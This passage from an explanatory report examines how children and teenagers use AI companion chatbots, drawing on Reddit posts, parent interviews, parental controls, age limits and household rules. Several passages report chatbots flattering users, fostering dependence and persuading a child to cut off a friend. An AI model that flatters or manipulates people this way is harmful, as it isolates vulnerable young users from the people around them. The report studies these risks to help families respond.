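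| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to how visible each problem is to someone outside the conversation. A parent can notice that a child is awake at two in the morning, and a sexual message stands out in a chat log. But parents tend to miss that a child is confiding in a chatbot, because a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks like any other.

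Parents' responses follow the same pattern. Parents described restricting use in 39% of their posts, for example by blocking an app or allowing fifteen minutes a day. In 37%, they described supervising use, usually by reading chat logs. In 32%, they talked with the child about rules or risks, most often about sexual content. Only 3% of posts mentioned parents and children using the chatbot together, and these involved young children.

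With 139 posts, each of the larger figures could be off by about eight percentage points, so the order of the first three is unreliable. Parents also tend to post when something has gone wrong, which probably inflates the figures for both sexual content and restrictions. An AI model did most of the sorting, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers on whether a post described emotional support as a benefit. The differences between 47% and 6% and between 27% and 5% are too large for these problems to fully explain.

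The posts show what parents try, but they aren't reliable evidence of whether it works. A child can evade supervision by deleting her chats, as one parent had already discovered. Supervision may also damage trust more than checking which apps a child has installed, because a log of private worries is much like a diary.

Parents appear to rarely talk with their children about using AI. Berkane and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the past six months. They also cite research in which parents worried about single events, such as a mention of suicide, while experts in child development looked for patterns over time. Parents are right to act on a mention of suicide, but dependence usually develops over many conversations, none of which looks alarming on its own.

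### What chatbot controls can do

Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* that companies' parental controls mainly determine whether, when and where a child can use a chatbot. Google lets parents switch its Gemini chatbot on or off, Apple lets them block the ChatGPT extension on its devices, and Amazon lets them set limits on time and content. These controls do little about what the chatbot says while the child is using it.

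Driscoll and colleagues asked 24 parents what they would change in 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. In one, a child asked whether to climb on the roof to see the stars better. Parents wanted the chatbot to find out what the child meant, explain any refusal and sometimes refer the child to a person. Most also wanted an alert when a conversation touched on something sensitive. OpenAI has announced similar alerts, along with age-appropriate rules for teenagers.

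Because danger is rare, most alerts may be false alarms, a problem that the interviews could not reveal. Suppose that ten of every 10,000 conversations show a child in real danger. A system that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would send about 109 alerts, only nine of them genuine. After eleven false alarms, a parent may not read the next alert carefully. Flagging fewer harmless conversations would help, but the system would then usually miss more dangerous ones.

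An alert triggered by a single message would also miss dependence that grows slowly. A weekly summary might do better. It could tell parents, for instance, that their son had talked with the same character for 14 hours, mostly after midnight, without quoting the conversations. That would show them the pattern and leave him some privacy.

Neither the interviews nor the Reddit study measured whether controls from OpenAI, Meta or Character.AI reduce use or prevent harm. The companies are best placed to find out. They could give a new control to a random half of the families who sign up for it, then compare the two groups on how much the children chat, how late at night, and how they are doing a few months later. Until such results are public, parents should treat the controls as a way to enforce a household rule, not as proof that a chatbot is safe.

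### Age limits on companions

Character.AI has gone further than most companies by removing open-ended chat for minors, so parents don't have to argue with their children about using it. Whether this protects children depends on how well the company identifies minors and what those children do after losing access.

The first problem has already occurred in Australia, where many children kept their social media accounts because the platform accepted a false birth date. The second may be worse for companion apps, because so many products can replace them. Among the teenagers' posts that named a platform, 62% mentioned Character.AI, but 28% mentioned ChatGPT, which is not sold as a companion. An age limit on companion apps alone would therefore still let teenagers use a general assistant for much the same purpose. A limit on every chatbot would also block useful functions, such as help with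 chemistry homework.

Measuring whether Character.AI's decision reduced the number of children with an AI companion would require usage figures from other companies too, because minors who left Character.AI may have moved to another app. Teenagers' posts from before and after the change might give an early indication.

An abrupt cut-off could also do harm. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, its users' posts on Reddit became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health, especially among people who had described their companion as a partner. The Replika users were not children losing access to Character.AI, but the Berkane posts include a teenager who asked during an outage how to hold back suicidal thoughts without the chatbot. Before a company closes children's accounts or a parent deletes the app, they should probably warn the child and make sure the child has a person to turn to.

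### Does anyone notice when a child quits?

Parent pacts exist because a child without a smartphone misses the group chat. Giving up an AI companion usually doesn't cut a child off from friends in this way. If a girl stops talking to a character on PolyBuzz, her friends' plans don't change, and they may never know she used it. In terms of the earlier payoff example, she loses about the same by going without a companion whether none of her classmates has one or all of them do, so one family can refuse without waiting for the others.

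A child who gives up an AI chatbot loses something private, which may be comfort, a story she has been writing for months or the only thing she can talk to at midnight. Some teenagers on Reddit described having an AI friend and lacking human ones. A child like that has little standing among classmates to lose by quitting, yet quitting may be harder for her than leaving Instagram is for a popular child.

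Privacy also removes a source of protection. When a boy posts something cruel or foolish on social media, a friend may object, and somebody may tell his parents. When a chatbot encourages the same idea, nobody else sees the conversation.

Some of the social trap remains, though. Snapchat's My AI is part of an app that teenagers need to keep in touch with their friends. If classmates use ChatGPT for homework, a child who doesn't may get lower marks, even if she learns more. Parents then face the same pressure as with smartphones.

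The deactivation experiment suggests that one person's chatbot use can also affect their friends, who no longer get the questions that go to the chatbot. If half a class confides in chatbots, the other half has fewer people who confide in them, whatever rules their own parents set. One young person on Reddit described competing with Character.AI for a girlfriend's attention. A family that quits alone would recover only part of this lost contact, because their friends would still be spending time with chatbots.

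Researchers could test this by asking teenagers who use AI companions the questions Bursztyn asked about TikTok and Instagram. If the teenagers would want much less money to quit along with everyone at their school than to quit alone, pacts to quit together would be useful here too. If they would want about the same amount either way, using companions is mostly a private habit.

### What changes for pacts, schools and homes

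A smartphone pact would keep AI companions off children's phones but not off the family laptop. The main benefit of a pact is that no child is the only one without something, which matters less for companions. Parents who already meet about phones could still help each other by sharing what they learn about companion apps. In the Reddit posts, parents named a companion app half as often as teenagers did, and PolyBuzz usually came up because a parent had just found it on a child's phone.

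School phone bans probably matter less for chatbots than for social media, because the chatbot use that worries parents tends to happen at home and late at night. A ban also leaves chatbots available on school laptops unless the school blocks them. Schools could still protect the small requests for help that people now seem to take to AI instead of each other, for example by having pupils ask a classmate before a chatbot.

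A night-time curfew fits better because it prevents three-hour conversations in bed, protects sleep and doesn't require a parent to read anything. Families in the British government's pilots also found it the easiest rule to enforce. But a chatbot can still persuade a child in a ten-minute afternoon conversation that she was right to cut off a friend.

There are other reasons why hours of use may not be the best target. In the deactivation experiment, heavier daily users gained no more from stopping than lighter ones. In the trial of a flattering chatbot, people talked to it only every other day, yet the flattering version left them less satisfied with other people. A parent deciding whether to step in should pay more attention to what the child has stopped telling other people than to how many hours the child spends with the chatbot.

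The remaining option is for parents to talk with their children, which surveys of older media found almost unrelated to problematic use. With companion chatbots, talking has a different purpose, which is to find out whether a teenager relies on one for comfort. A parent can see few signs of this and will usually hear about it only from the teenager. Berkane and colleagues point out that sitting beside teenagers while they chat is unlikely to help, because few will confide in a companion with a parent watching. It seems more promising for parents to try the app alone first, then ask what the teenager likes about it and when it has been wrong.

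A trial of such conversations would be cheap. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of families to have one each week and to follow a rule that everyone, parents included, takes a personal problem to a person before a chatbot. After three months, they could ask the teenagers whom they had last told about something that upset them.
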